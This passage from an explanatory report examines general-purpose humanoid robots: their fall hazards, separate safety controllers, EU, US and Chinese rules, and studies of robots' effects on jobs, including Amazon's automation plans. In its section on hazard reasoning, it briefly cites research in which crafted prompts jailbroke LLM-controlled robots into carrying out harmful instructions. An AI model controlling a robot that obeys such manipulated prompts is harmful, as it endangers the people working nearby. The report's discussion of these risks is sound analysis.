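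An update that the manufacturer planned would usually not count as a substantial modification, although the original risk assessment should have covered it. If a factory retrained its robot to handle sheets of glass, and then had to add a guard and change the safety controls, that probably would be a substantial modification. The factory would then take on a manufacturer's legal duties for the parts of the machine that the change affects.

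### Why cutting the power doesn't make a balancing robot safe

A robot that balances on two legs falls over when it loses power, whereas a fixed arm's brakes hold it in place. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) reports that this problem was a major topic at an industry conference, where experts discussed falls and unpredictable motion as new risks of legged robots.

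A falling robot can do serious harm. A 60-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases up to about 530 joules when it topples, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from over five metres. A robot 1.7 metres tall can also hit someone 1.7 metres away. In the earlier example, an emergency stop at 0.9 metres would keep a fixed arm from reaching the person, but cutting a humanoid's power at that distance could drop the robot on them.

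European rules on stopping partly allow for this. An emergency stop must end the dangerous process quickly "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements, so a humanoid could kneel before its motors switch off. An ordinary stop can leave the motors on if the control system monitors the robot. However, a power failure must not create a dangerous situation, and the machine must be stable enough not to fall. A legged robot may therefore need either a reserve battery and a controller that can still lower it to the floor after a fault, or a clear area around it large enough for a fall.

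A robot with a wide, wheeled base can stay upright without power. Some wheeled robots have to balance actively, though, so they can still fall if they lose power.

ISO 25785-1 is a new standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. According to MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, it was proposed because ISO 10218 didn't address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excluded balancing robots, and the one for service robots didn't cover industrial sites. Development began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, a robot parts supplier with staff in the working group.

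The standard is still a draft. In June 2026 ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was at the committee stage, in which national experts comment on the text before a wider vote. DIN's *Robotics* shows that a project to adopt it as a European standard began in March. In September Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) described a guide covering five ISO texts on humanoids and legged robots, none of which had been published. ISO 25785-1 had no announced publication date.

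When finished, the first part of ISO's standard for balancing robots will cover only the robot itself and will exclude dangerous loads, as ISO 10218 does. ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into a workplace. A warehouse that buys a legged humanoid before the standard is published has to build its safety case from general principles and standards for other machines. Agility says that Digit 5 can work safely beside people, but customers can't yet check that claim against a published standard for balancing robots.

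### A separate safety layer

The main response to these difficulties is to verify a separate safety controller instead of the policy. This controller has its own certified sensors and can limit the robot's speed, force and working area, whatever movement the policy requests. It can be small, fixed and conventional.

The separation example shows how such a layer could work. Assume for simplicity that the robot always takes 0.3 seconds to stop, and leave out the allowances for reach and sensor error. If the nearest person is *d* metres away, the highest safe speed is

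v = (d − 0.64) / 0.25

in metres per second. At 0.89 metres, the layer allows 1 metre a second. At 0.75 metres it allows 0.44, and at 0.64 it stops the robot. If the policy requests 2 metres a second, the layer reduces the speed or stops the arm.

The policy can then change every week without weakening this protection, as long as the robot's reach, brakes and loads stay within the limits used in the calculation. The Machinery Regulation supports this division by prohibiting any change to safety settings, by the machine or its operators, that could create a dangerous situation, including changes during a learning phase. It also requires that a lost network connection not create a dangerous situation, which matters for robots whose policies run in a distant data centre.

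The regulation also covers machines whose operating modes need different protection. Such a machine must have a selector that can be locked in each mode, or another way to restrict who uses it. A factory could treat each approved job as a mode with its own speed limit, gripper and working area. A robot could then switch among 20 assessed jobs, and only a 21st would need a new assessment. This would make much of a general-purpose robot's flexibility available now, though workers couldn't give it arbitrary instructions.

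A safety layer that measures only positions, speeds and forces can't detect dangers that involve none of them. A robot could obey every limit and still put a leaking battery next to a heater, pour the wrong chemical into a tank or stack boxes so badly that they fall an hour later. Stopping isn't always safe either, because a robot that freezes while holding a heavy part over someone's hands leaves that person in danger.

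Safety layers also reduce output. In a busy aisle, a robot that stops whenever someone comes within two metres may hardly move. With better person detection, the robot could distinguish a worker from a trolley and use smaller margins. But the detection system may itself use machine learning. The Agility Effect, an engineering company's magazine, gives the example of an AI that recognises people or detects an arm reaching towards the robot. The safety case would then again depend partly on a learned model, although one with a much narrower task than the policy.

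Research covers some of these dangers much better than others. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most concerned physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards, though an attacker who controls the robot's software could cause the movements that the physical safeguards are meant to prevent.

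### Could a capable robot avoid more hazards?

One argument is that a broad model makes a robot safer because the robot can respond to hazards that nobody listed in advance. A scripted arm follows its path even if someone has put a gas bottle in the way. A robot with cameras and a broad model might recognise the bottle, detect oil on the floor or turn a knife so that its handle faces a colleague. Experienced workers respond to unlisted hazards all the time, and factories don't write a risk assessment for every object that a person might pick up.

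*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, introduces ASIMOV, an early benchmark for testing how well models judge whether robot behaviour is desirable in risky situations. Some of the situations come from hospital injury reports. The researchers also gave the models written rules of behaviour. With the best rules, which a model had helped to generate, agreement with human judgements reached 84.3%, higher than with human-written rules or no rules.

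Models have improved a great deal since then, so a current one would probably do better. But even 99% agreement would be hard to compare with a performance level, because agreement is scored per question and a performance level is defined by dangerous failures per hour. A robot that made one hazard judgement a minute and got 1% of them wrong would make a mistake about every 100 minutes. Most of those mistakes might be harmless, but a safety function at performance level d must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

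Speed is another limit. The vision-language model in Agia's Sentinel system took 14 seconds to answer, and a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about 22 metres in that time. A model this slow can still be used to decide whether a robot should begin a task or pick up a certain bottle, but it can't replace a scanner that has to stop an arm within a fraction of a second.

People can also manipulate a model's judgement with prompts, which have no effect on a fence or a fixed speed limit. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues used carefully written prompts to get three robot systems controlled by language models to carry out harmful instructions.

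A robot that can improvise can avoid an unexpected hazard, but it can also create one, as when GEN-1 makes a movement that its owner did not plan. If the same model moves the robot and checks for danger, one misread image can cause both the wrong movement and the failure to stop it. Hazard reasoning is therefore most useful when added to an independent safety layer. The reasoning could prevent the battery and chemical accidents that the layer misses, while the layer keeps the robot from hitting someone when the reasoning fails.

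### European law from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess six categories of product, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Two of these categories cover safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". They could include a learned system that stops the robot when it detects a person, but would not include a policy that only moves boxes, because moving boxes is not a safety function.

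Lawyers and engineers still disagree about what "self-evolving" means. Most machine-learning systems stop learning before they are sold, so a narrow reading covers few products. Intertek (2025) argues that, under the regulation, the term depends on what a system can do, so a model with fixed parameters may count. Intertek sells testing and certification and would gain from the wider reading. The European Commission is writing a guide that should help, but in October 2026 its editors had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

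The control system of a self-evolving machine must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". A general-purpose robot with no defined task would be very hard to reconcile with this requirement. A manufacturer could define the task as broadly as "moving objects under 16 kilograms", but its risk assessment would then have to cover everything the definition allows.

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, was originally due to apply to machinery as well. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, moved machinery into the part of the AI Act where the technical requirements for high-risk AI don't apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

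The amendment also clarifies that an AI system performs a safety function under the AI Act only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant only for automation or better performance doesn't qualify. This gives robot makers a reason to keep learned models out of their safety functions and use a conventional layer instead, which needs less paperwork and is easier to verify. But the policy that controls what the robot picks up may then never undergo the strictest checks.

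According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a manufacturer should in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two. KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change for machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards and also to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

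From January 2027 until as late as August 2028, European manufacturers may have to meet the general safety requirements without the detailed ones for AI. According to Le Fil Robotique, the applicable standards also depend on how a company uses a robot, so a buyer who wants one humanoid to work both on a production line and as a service robot may have to consider two sets of standards.

### American and Chinese rules

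The United States has no general approval process for factory robots. Instead, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces broad duties on employers, who must protect workers from recognised hazards that could cause death or serious injury, guard dangerous machine parts, and disconnect energy sources before maintenance. The R15.06 standard is voluntary, but OSHA can use it as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard.

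These duties apply to a robot whether or not its task is fixed, so American law can accommodate general-purpose robots more easily than European law. But it gives employers less guidance on how much protection is enough, and they may find out only after an accident. Le Fil Robotique reports that Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has asked American policymakers to rely on voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks instead of binding rules. This would benefit Agility, which could put new robots to work without waiting for regulators.

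In July 2026 the US government banned humanoid robots made abroad, according to Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026). The ban is based on where a company makes its robots, so it does not show whether an American-made humanoid is safe beside a worker.

China is writing standards specifically for humanoids. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the country's market regulator had approved six by October 2026, including one on how the robots perceive their environment. The industry ministry has proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028. Its draft plan includes requirements for industrial settings and common ways to grade what a humanoid can do, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

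According to Robot Today, a trade website, safety certification in North America covers the application, whereas a Chinese framework grades the robot's intelligence. Grading the robot suits a general-purpose machine better, because the grade could stay with it when it changes jobs. But this works only if a robot that performs well in some jobs also performs well in others, and the evidence on transfer gives little reason to assume that yet. A grade also wouldn't show whether the robot's next job involves hazards such as acid.

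### Injuries around warehouse robots

The best injury data is on task-specific robots. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes a study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran of annual injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries (those that made people miss days of work) but 77% more non-severe injuries.

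Whether total injuries rise depends on the earlier mix of severe and minor injuries. If a warehouse had equal numbers of each before, these percentage changes would raise the total by nearly 19%. The total would fall only if severe injuries had been about twice as common as minor ones.

Robots can take over dangerous work, which may explain the fall in severe injuries. The researchers also expected that the remaining workers might do less varied tasks at a faster pace, which can strain the body without any contact with a robot. Fences and force limits don't protect against this strain, and a safety assessment that covers only the machine will miss it.

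Simple comparisons between Amazon warehouses show much higher injury rates at sites with robots. OnLabor cites a report that found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, over 54% more than at other Amazon sites. An investigation by the news organisation Reveal, summarised by Engadget, found a rate 50% higher at robotic sites between 2016 and 2019. Robotic warehouses may also differ in size, products and workload, and these comparisons can't separate those differences from the effect of the robots.

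Different definitions of "serious" may also explain part of the conflict. These reports included injuries that moved workers to lighter duties, while Burtch and colleagues counted an injury as severe only if the worker missed days of work. A sore shoulder that led to light duties could therefore be serious in the reports and minor in the study. The study is better evidence about the effect of robots because it uses several years of records from many sites, but it shows only associations within one company.

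Individual accidents show hazards that averages can hide. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* describes the death of a warehouse worker in an accident with a driverless forklift in Washington State, and incidents with robots that severely injured two other workers. A driverless forklift has a narrow task, so a fixed task doesn't guarantee safety.

General-purpose robots have not worked long enough for a comparable study. Agility's 65,000 hours equal about 32 years of full-time work, much of it behind barriers. Even if one person had worked near each Digit the whole time and nobody had been hurt, the 95% upper limit on the serious injury rate would be about nine per 100 workers a year, which is higher than the rate at Amazon's robotic warehouses.

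## How does the breadth of a robot change which workers it displaces?

A task-specific robot usually takes over one part of a job or one kind of job, so the workers it displaces can often find similar work nearby. A robot that could do most of the tasks in a warehouse would leave displaced warehouse workers with fewer similar jobs to move to, and many employers might buy it at about the same time. How fast employers install the robots, and whether they lay people off or just stop hiring, may matter as much as breadth.

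### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the model that most research on robots and jobs now uses. In their model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and an employer gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. Automation then changes the demand for labour in three ways:

- Displacement effect: machines take over tasks that workers did, so less of the value of production goes to wages.
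- Productivity effect: production becomes cheaper, sales grow, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do.
- New tasks: people start doing work that did not exist before, such as repairing the machines.

In simplified form, total wages are

W = sY

where *Y* is the value of everything produced and *s* is the share of it that workers receive. The displacement effect lowers *s*, new tasks raise it, and the productivity effect raises *Y*. If robots cut the workers' share from 60% to 54%, production has to grow by 11% to keep total wages the same.

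A machine that is slightly cheaper than a worker displaces as much labour as a very cheap one, but it adds much less output. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work at $25 an hour, and a robot takes over two of them. If the robot costs $24 for each hour of work it replaces, the product's cost falls from $250 to $248, or 0.8%. If the robot costs $5 an hour, the cost falls to $210, or 16%. In both cases each product needs 20% less human work, so sales would have to rise by 25% to keep everyone employed. A 16% price cut might raise sales that much for some products, but a 0.8% cut would not.

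Acemoglu and Restrepo call technology like the $24 robot "so-so" automation. A leased Digit that costs about as much per hour as a warehouse worker would fit that description.

### What earlier robots did to jobs and wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested their model on American data in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). Nobody records how many robots each town has, so they estimated it from the town's industries. According to MIT Sloan, they used data on robots in 19 industries and on workers in 722 commuting zones, which are areas where most people both live and work. In simplified form, a zone's exposure to robots is

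exposure = Σ (share of the zone's workers in industry *j*) × (new robots per worker in industry *j*)

summed over all the industries. If 20% of a zone's workers make cars, and carmakers add 100 robots per 1,000 workers, the car industry alone gives the zone an exposure of 20 robots per 1,000 workers. An industry might also buy robots because its sales are booming, which would hide job losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore relied on how many robots the same industries had installed in other rich countries.

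Between 1990 and 2007, American industry added about one robot per thousand workers. MIT Sloan reports that in areas exposed to robots, the share of people with jobs fell by 0.39 percentage points and wages fell by 0.77%, compared with areas that had no exposure. That is a loss of about six local jobs per robot. The national effect is smaller because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods. Nationally, one more robot per thousand workers is estimated to lower the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

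Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* converts the national figure into 3.3 workers per robot. If about 60% of people have jobs, one robot per 1,000 workers is one per about 1,670 people, and 0.2% of 1,670 is 3.3. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2017 working paper gave a range of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, so the published estimate is near the low end. They also found that the most exposed zones had not followed different trends from other zones before 1990, and that imports from China and Mexico did not explain the losses.

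In Germany, the same method gave a different result. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) studied 402 local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. Robots reduced factory employment, but new service jobs, mostly in local services for other businesses, made up for the whole loss. An earlier version, *German Robots*, estimated that each robot destroyed two manufacturing jobs. In one of the 2021 paper's simpler estimates, an area highly exposed to robots gained about 100 more jobs than a less exposed one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

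Dauth and colleagues also followed individual workers through social security records. People who already worked in the affected plants became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new and better-paid role. Those who had to leave their plant lost earnings and did not easily regain them. Young people bore most of the loss of factory jobs, because plants hired fewer of them and they started their careers in services instead. More of them also chose university over vocational training, so they may not be worse off in the long run.

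In *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour worked, or about 5% over the whole period. Robots also lowered prices. In an early version of the paper, they found no significant effect on total hours worked, but some evidence that low-skilled and middle-skilled workers lost hours.

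Firm-level studies report the most favourable results. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots produced 20% to 25% more within four years and employed about 10% more people on average. Over the same period, firms that did not adopt robots lost many jobs.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different things. A firm with robots can cut its prices and take customers from a rival, so it may add workers while employment across the industry falls. The Spanish result therefore doesn't contradict the American one. Comparisons between industries, like those by Graetz and Michaels, miss jobs that appear or disappear elsewhere, such as in the shops where factory workers spend their wages.

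Comparisons between places include those local effects. But they only show how more exposed places did relative to less exposed ones, so they miss changes that affect every place equally, such as lower prices across the country. To get a national figure, economists have to add assumptions about trade between regions.

The two teams used nearly the same method, so the gap in displacement between the United States and Germany needs another explanation. Dauth and colleagues found that displacement was about half as large in Germany and concentrated in areas with weaker unions. Where unions were stronger, employers may have had more reason to move workers into new roles than to dismiss them. If so, the same robot may displace more workers in places where they have less bargaining power.

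All these studies measured task-specific robots. The American, German and cross-country teams used figures from the International Federation of Robotics, which defines an industrial robot as "multipurpose" because a factory can reprogram it to weld, paint or pack. In practice, though, integrators set up each arm for one job. The definition also excludes machines that can only ever do one thing, such as conveyors, so the studies provide little evidence about the narrowest automation.

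Newer research hasn't filled the gap. *Training or Retiring?*, by Bertermann and colleagues, examines retraining as a response to robots and trade in Germany, but it covers 1994 to 2014. Hardly any general-purpose robots are at work, so their effects can't yet appear in employment statistics. For now, anyone who wants to know how a broad robot would affect jobs has to reason from the model.

### A warehouse job with five tasks

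Suppose a warehouse has 100 workers who divide their time equally between five tasks: unloading boxes, carrying totes, picking items, packing orders and dealing with problems such as damaged goods. Narrow robots take over unloading and carrying, which make up 40% of the work. The warehouse charges $10 an order, of which $5 goes to wages. The robots cost $1 an order, half as much as the labour they could replace, and the warehouse passes any saving on to its customers.

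How many people it still needs depends on whether managers can regroup the three remaining tasks into full-time jobs. If they can, 60 people do all the picking, packing and problem-solving. But a packer may have to wait at the station for the next tote, and then some of the freed time is lost. The number of workers is

N = 100(1 − 0.4g)(10/P)^ε

where *g* is the share of the freed time that managers manage to use, *P* is the new price of an order, and *ε* is how strongly sales respond to price. With *ε* = 2, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%.

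| Freed time put to use | Price per order | Workers if sales stay the same | Workers if ε = 1 | Workers if ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $10 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| All | $9 | 60 | 67 | 74 |

If managers can use only half of the freed time, the savings in wages exactly cover the cost of the robots. Twenty people lose their jobs and customers gain nothing, which is another case of so-so automation. If managers can't use any of it, the warehouse still needs all 100 workers and has no reason to buy robots that only add to its costs. Even with perfect regrouping, sales would have to respond very strongly (*ε* of almost 5) to bring employment back to 100.

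If one general-purpose robot does all five tasks, again at half the cost of labour, the price falls to $7.50 and, with *ε* = 2, sales rise by 78%. The extra orders create no work for the original staff, because robots do every task. If the robots need ten people to supervise and repair them at the original volume, the price is $8, and higher sales raise that number to about 16. Growth therefore helps only the few people who look after the robots, whereas in the narrow case it helps the remaining pickers and packers.

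Displaced workers also have fewer similar jobs to move to. Imagine a town with ten such warehouses, where 40% of workers leave their jobs each year and need replacing:

- One warehouse installs narrow robots and displaces 40 people. The other nine fill 360 openings a year, so 40 jobs is about six weeks of their hiring.
- All ten install narrow robots and displace 400 people. The 600 remaining jobs produce 240 openings a year, so absorbing everyone takes 20 months.
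- All ten install general robots and displace up to 1,000 people. Almost no openings remain in warehouse work, and anyone who wants a job has to learn another trade or move away.

The number of workers that task-specific robots displace depends on how many sites adopt them. These robots tend to spread site by site, whereas one software update might prepare general-purpose robots for work in warehouses, shops and kitchens at once. Workers in several industries could then lose their jobs in the same year. This is close to a worst case, since owners would still have to buy the robots and make each site safe, which would take time.

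Displacement can also be hard to see when turnover is high. A warehouse with 40% annual turnover could shrink from 100 workers to 60 in a year without laying anyone off. The people it would otherwise have hired lose out, much like the young Germans who started their careers in services because the car plants weren't recruiting.

### Amazon's plan to hire fewer people

Amazon's robotics team planned for displacement of this kind, according to internal documents that the New York Times reported on in October 2025. By 2027, the company could avoid hiring more than 160,000 Americans it would otherwise need and save about 30 cents on each item (Nusca, 2025, *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*). The Independent's *Amazon ‘plans to replace more than half a million workers with robots’* gives an estimate of more than 600,000 avoided hires by 2033, while sales double. The team expected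 automation to "flatten Amazon's hiring curve over the next 10 years", according to GeekWire's *Amazon meets the media*.

Amazon had almost 1.2 million employees in the United States, so 600,000 is about half its American workforce. Cheaper handling would do little to increase demand, because a saving of 30 cents is 1.5% of the price of a $20 item. The expected doubling of sales must come mostly from other causes, such as population growth and people shopping online more often.

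Amazon objected to how the press reported the documents. Its spokesperson Kelly Nantel said that they reflected one team's view and not the overall hiring strategy. She also said that the 600,000 figure concerned possible future hiring, not current staff, according to CE Report's *Amazon responds to misleading job loss claims*. She was right about the figure, and headlines about replacing half a million workers were misleading. Her claim about one team is less convincing because, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon's robotics plan may slash 600,000 jobs in future*, executives told the board they aimed to copy a highly automated site in Shreveport, Louisiana, at about 40 facilities by the end of 2027.

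Amazon's Shreveport warehouse needs about 25% fewer workers than a site without the automation. In *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question*, Del Rey (2025) asked Amazon's chief robotics technologist, Tye Brady, whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might have fewer in future, and Brady said it could have a thousand or more. Both could be true, but a building that needs 25% fewer people for the same work has to handle a third more orders to employ as many as before. When Church asked Brady about jobs in *No Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout*, he would not guarantee that all of them would remain.

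### Amazon's workforce since the leak

Amazon's total headcount has hardly changed. The Independent put it at 1.56 million people in October 2025, and IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026) cites more than 1.5 million from the company's 2025 annual report. In November 2026, *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) put the number of robots at well over a million, perhaps 1.5 million, and the number of employees at roughly the same. Amazon also announced record Christmas hiring for 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers*).

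These totals can't show whether the plan is working, because nobody outside Amazon knows how many people it would have hired without robots. They also combine warehouse and office staff, and Christmas jobs are temporary. Staffing per site is more informative. The average Amazon facility had about 670 employees in 2025, the fewest in 16 years. Del Rey points out that part of the fall comes from new delivery stations, which are smaller than warehouses and employ fewer people.

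Amazon's office workers have so far been more likely than its warehouse workers to face a layoff announcement, while automation in the warehouses mainly prevents new jobs from being created. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs, or 4%, in October 2025, and *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (James, 2026) reports hundreds more cuts in retail and human resources in December 2026. Del Rey warns against attributing the 2025 cuts mostly to AI.

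At Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, hundreds of robots move goods, sort parcels and shift carts. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that people there do more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting than before. When asked whether robots might eventually take over warehouse jobs, including his own, a senior manager at the site answered "Who knows?" (IBTimes UK, *'Who Knows?'*, 2026). In Garner, North Carolina, a large robotic system now stows items on a floor where people used to work. *What will the robot jobs apocalypse look like?* (QOSHE, 2026) describes the robots as already crowding out workers.

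The regrouped jobs have advantages and drawbacks for the workers who stay. IT之家 describes an analysis of Reddit posts by Amazon workers, who found robotic warehouses less physically demanding but more mentally draining because the work was faster and more repetitive. If robots do the carrying, a picker no longer gets to walk between picks.

Amazon's next target for automation is its delivery stations, where workers sort parcels and prepare them for the vans. *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) reports on an internal plan called Project Tetromino. According to *亚马逊(AMZN.US)仓储自动化再提速! 豪掷5.3亿美元推出”四连方”项目，配送效率飙升2.5倍* (金融界, 2026), the planners wanted a $103 million pilot in 2028, five more stations in 2029 at about $85 million each, and another ten in 2030. They expected these stations to be about 2.5 times as efficient as today's. Amazon disputes the costs and dates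 and says the project is an early concept.

Such plans often change. Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms, in October 2025. By February 2026 it had stopped using the system in its operations, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025). The hiring forecasts from 2025 depended on new machines working, so they could easily be too high.

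### Repairing robots and controlling them from a distance

Amazon's managers often point to the new jobs that robots create. In WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots*, the company says work at its warehouse in Wilmington, Delaware, shifts from physical labour to quality management and robot maintenance. 41NBC's *Inside Amazon’s robot-powered future* features Aaron Martin, who stocked bins in a warehouse four years earlier and now works with the robots that stock them. Del Rey notes that jobs fixing and managing robots pay better than the average warehouse role.

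Maintenance jobs can employ only a fraction of displaced workers. If every displaced worker became a full-time technician at higher pay, the warehouse would spend more on wages than before and have to pay for the robots as well. Maintenance jobs also tend to suit people with technical training.

General-purpose robots could make maintenance jobs even scarcer. A site that replaces six kinds of specialized machine with one kind of robot no longer needs people who know each machine, and it can swap in a spare when a robot breaks and send the broken one back to the maker. But a humanoid has many more joints that can wear out than a shelf-carrying robot, so it may need more repairs. Nobody has published repair hours for a large fleet, so the net effect on maintenance jobs is unknown.

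Teleoperation is a newer kind of job, and employers can move it abroad. Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, reported in 2025 that about 60 people in Manila were monitoring robots that restock shelves in Japanese convenience stores. Each person watched about 50 robots and used a headset and controllers to take over when one dropped something. The robots replaced some shelf-stacking work in Japan but created far fewer jobs in the Philippines than there were robots.

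The number of operators depends on how often the robots need help:

operators = Rh/u

where *R* is the number of robots, *h* the share of time each needs a person, and *u* the share of an operator's shift that can go into helping without robots having to queue. If 100 robots need help 5% of the time and operators can be busy for half their shift, the owner needs ten. When better software cuts *h* to 1%, two are enough. Operators may even speed this up, because recordings of how they rescue a robot are useful training data. Some work also has to stay on site, since nobody in Manila can pick up a robot that has fallen over.

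Teleoperation could displace local workers before robots can do much on their own, because an employer wouldn't have to wait for better control software. Suppose an operator abroad earns $5 an hour and the robot costs $17 an hour. If the pair works as fast as a person on site, the total is $22 an hour, below the $30.50 that Agility uses for an American worker. At half that speed, the same work costs $44. Most teleoperated robots are slow, and a bad network connection makes them slower, so the savings are uncertain. If they become fast enough, warehouse workers would face the same competition from low-wage countries that call-centre workers already face.

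### Do narrow robots displace workers more gently?

The five-task example suggests that workers displaced by narrow robots fare better, because narrow robots leave more similar work behind. The history of American telephone operators, most of them young women, is less encouraging. Feigenbaum and Gross studied it in *Answering the Call of Automation*. Between 1920 and 1940, mechanical switches replaced manual exchanges in over half of the telephone network. The switches did only one thing, but they eliminated most operators' jobs in the cities that installed them. Ten years later, former operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or out of work. Later generations of young women found as many jobs as before, in offices and services.

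A narrow machine can be this harmful when a job consists almost entirely of the task it automates. A telephone operator whose exchange closed had no other tasks to combine into a new job. Many warehouse jobs are similar because large sites often keep people on one task all day. If the 100 workers in the example had each specialised, with 20 unloaders, 20 carriers and so on, two narrow robots would eliminate two occupations and leave the other three unchanged. All 40 workers in the eliminated occupations would need new roles.

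Narrow robots can also concentrate job losses in particular towns. In the average German area, predicted exposure rose by 4.6 robots per 1,000 workers over 20 years, but it rose far more in a few places. The most exposed were Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have plants. Tracy depends on warehouses in a similar way. KQED's *Warehouses Promise Jobs, But What Happens When the Robots Come?* notes that Amazon, Safeway, Restoration Hardware and other big retailers have warehouses there. If the same unloading robot worked for all of them, people who unload boxes in Tracy could lose their jobs at several employers at once.

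A company can also automate a whole site by combining task-specific robots. Project Tetromino would do this with parcel sorting and van loading, and none of its machines would need to be general-purpose. It makes little difference to a delivery station worker whether one robot takes over all the tasks or five robots take one each, although automating the station with task-specific robots would probably take longer.

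Early general-purpose robots could cause fairly little displacement. They are expensive and few, so buyers are likely to use them first on shifts that are hard to staff. Some teams at Amazon once warned that the company might run out of people to hire, partly because warehouse workers left or lost their jobs so quickly. A robot that fills a vacant job displaces no current worker, although it may remove pressure to raise wages. A buyer can also move a general-purpose robot between several jobs and have it do a few hours of each, so no worker loses a whole job at once.

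That would change once makers could build general robots in large numbers. A warehouse where 40% of workers leave every year can automate a tenth of its jobs annually and still keep hiring. If it automated 60% in a year, it would have to dismiss people, and with general robots, nearby warehouses might be doing the same. A car plant whose workers stay for decades would have to dismiss people at a much lower rate of automation, unless it could move them to other jobs. The German evidence suggests that the outcome would depend heavily on whether the plant had such jobs to offer, and these become harder to find as the number of tasks robots can do grows.

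## How long could the automation of physical work take?

Robots are unlikely to do most of the world's physical work before the second half of the 2030s, even if a very capable robot goes on sale soon, because manufacturers need years to build enough of them. Forecasts differ by decades because forecasters disagree about when such a robot will exist and are often predicting different events.

A forecast about physical work can refer to the date when a robot can first do a job, the date when the robot is cheap and reliable enough to buy, or the date when enough robots are installed to do most of that job. Humanoid robots can already move totes, as Digit has done in Georgia since 2023. It is still uncertain whether they are worth buying for this, because GXO's chief executive has yet to see a clear return. There are probably still only tens of Digits, so installation has barely begun.

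In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people make bad predictions because they confuse the stages of developing and deploying a technology. One of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. He estimates that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Finished software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. Technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as electricity and container shipping, needed over 50 years of continuous deployment.

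A forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive may not cover physical work. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra edits, quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI, which covers "most economically valuable work", and Wikipedia's, which covers only cognitive tasks. A forecast based on Wikipedia's definition could come true even if every warehouse still employed people to lift boxes.

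### Humanoid production to 2035

IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, so 50,000 is a reasonable guess for the whole year. If output then doubles every year, production *n* years after 2026 is

P(n) = 50,000 × 2^n

and the total built since the start of 2026 is

50,000 × (2^(n+1) − 1).

The table compares yearly doubling with a slower and a faster rate.

| Growth in output | Built in 2030 | Built in 2035 | Total, 2026–2035 |
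|---|---|---|---|
| 38% a year | 180,000 | 910,000 | 3.2 million |
| Doubling every year | 800,000 | 26 million | 51 million |
| Doubling every six months | 13 million | 13 billion | 17 billion |

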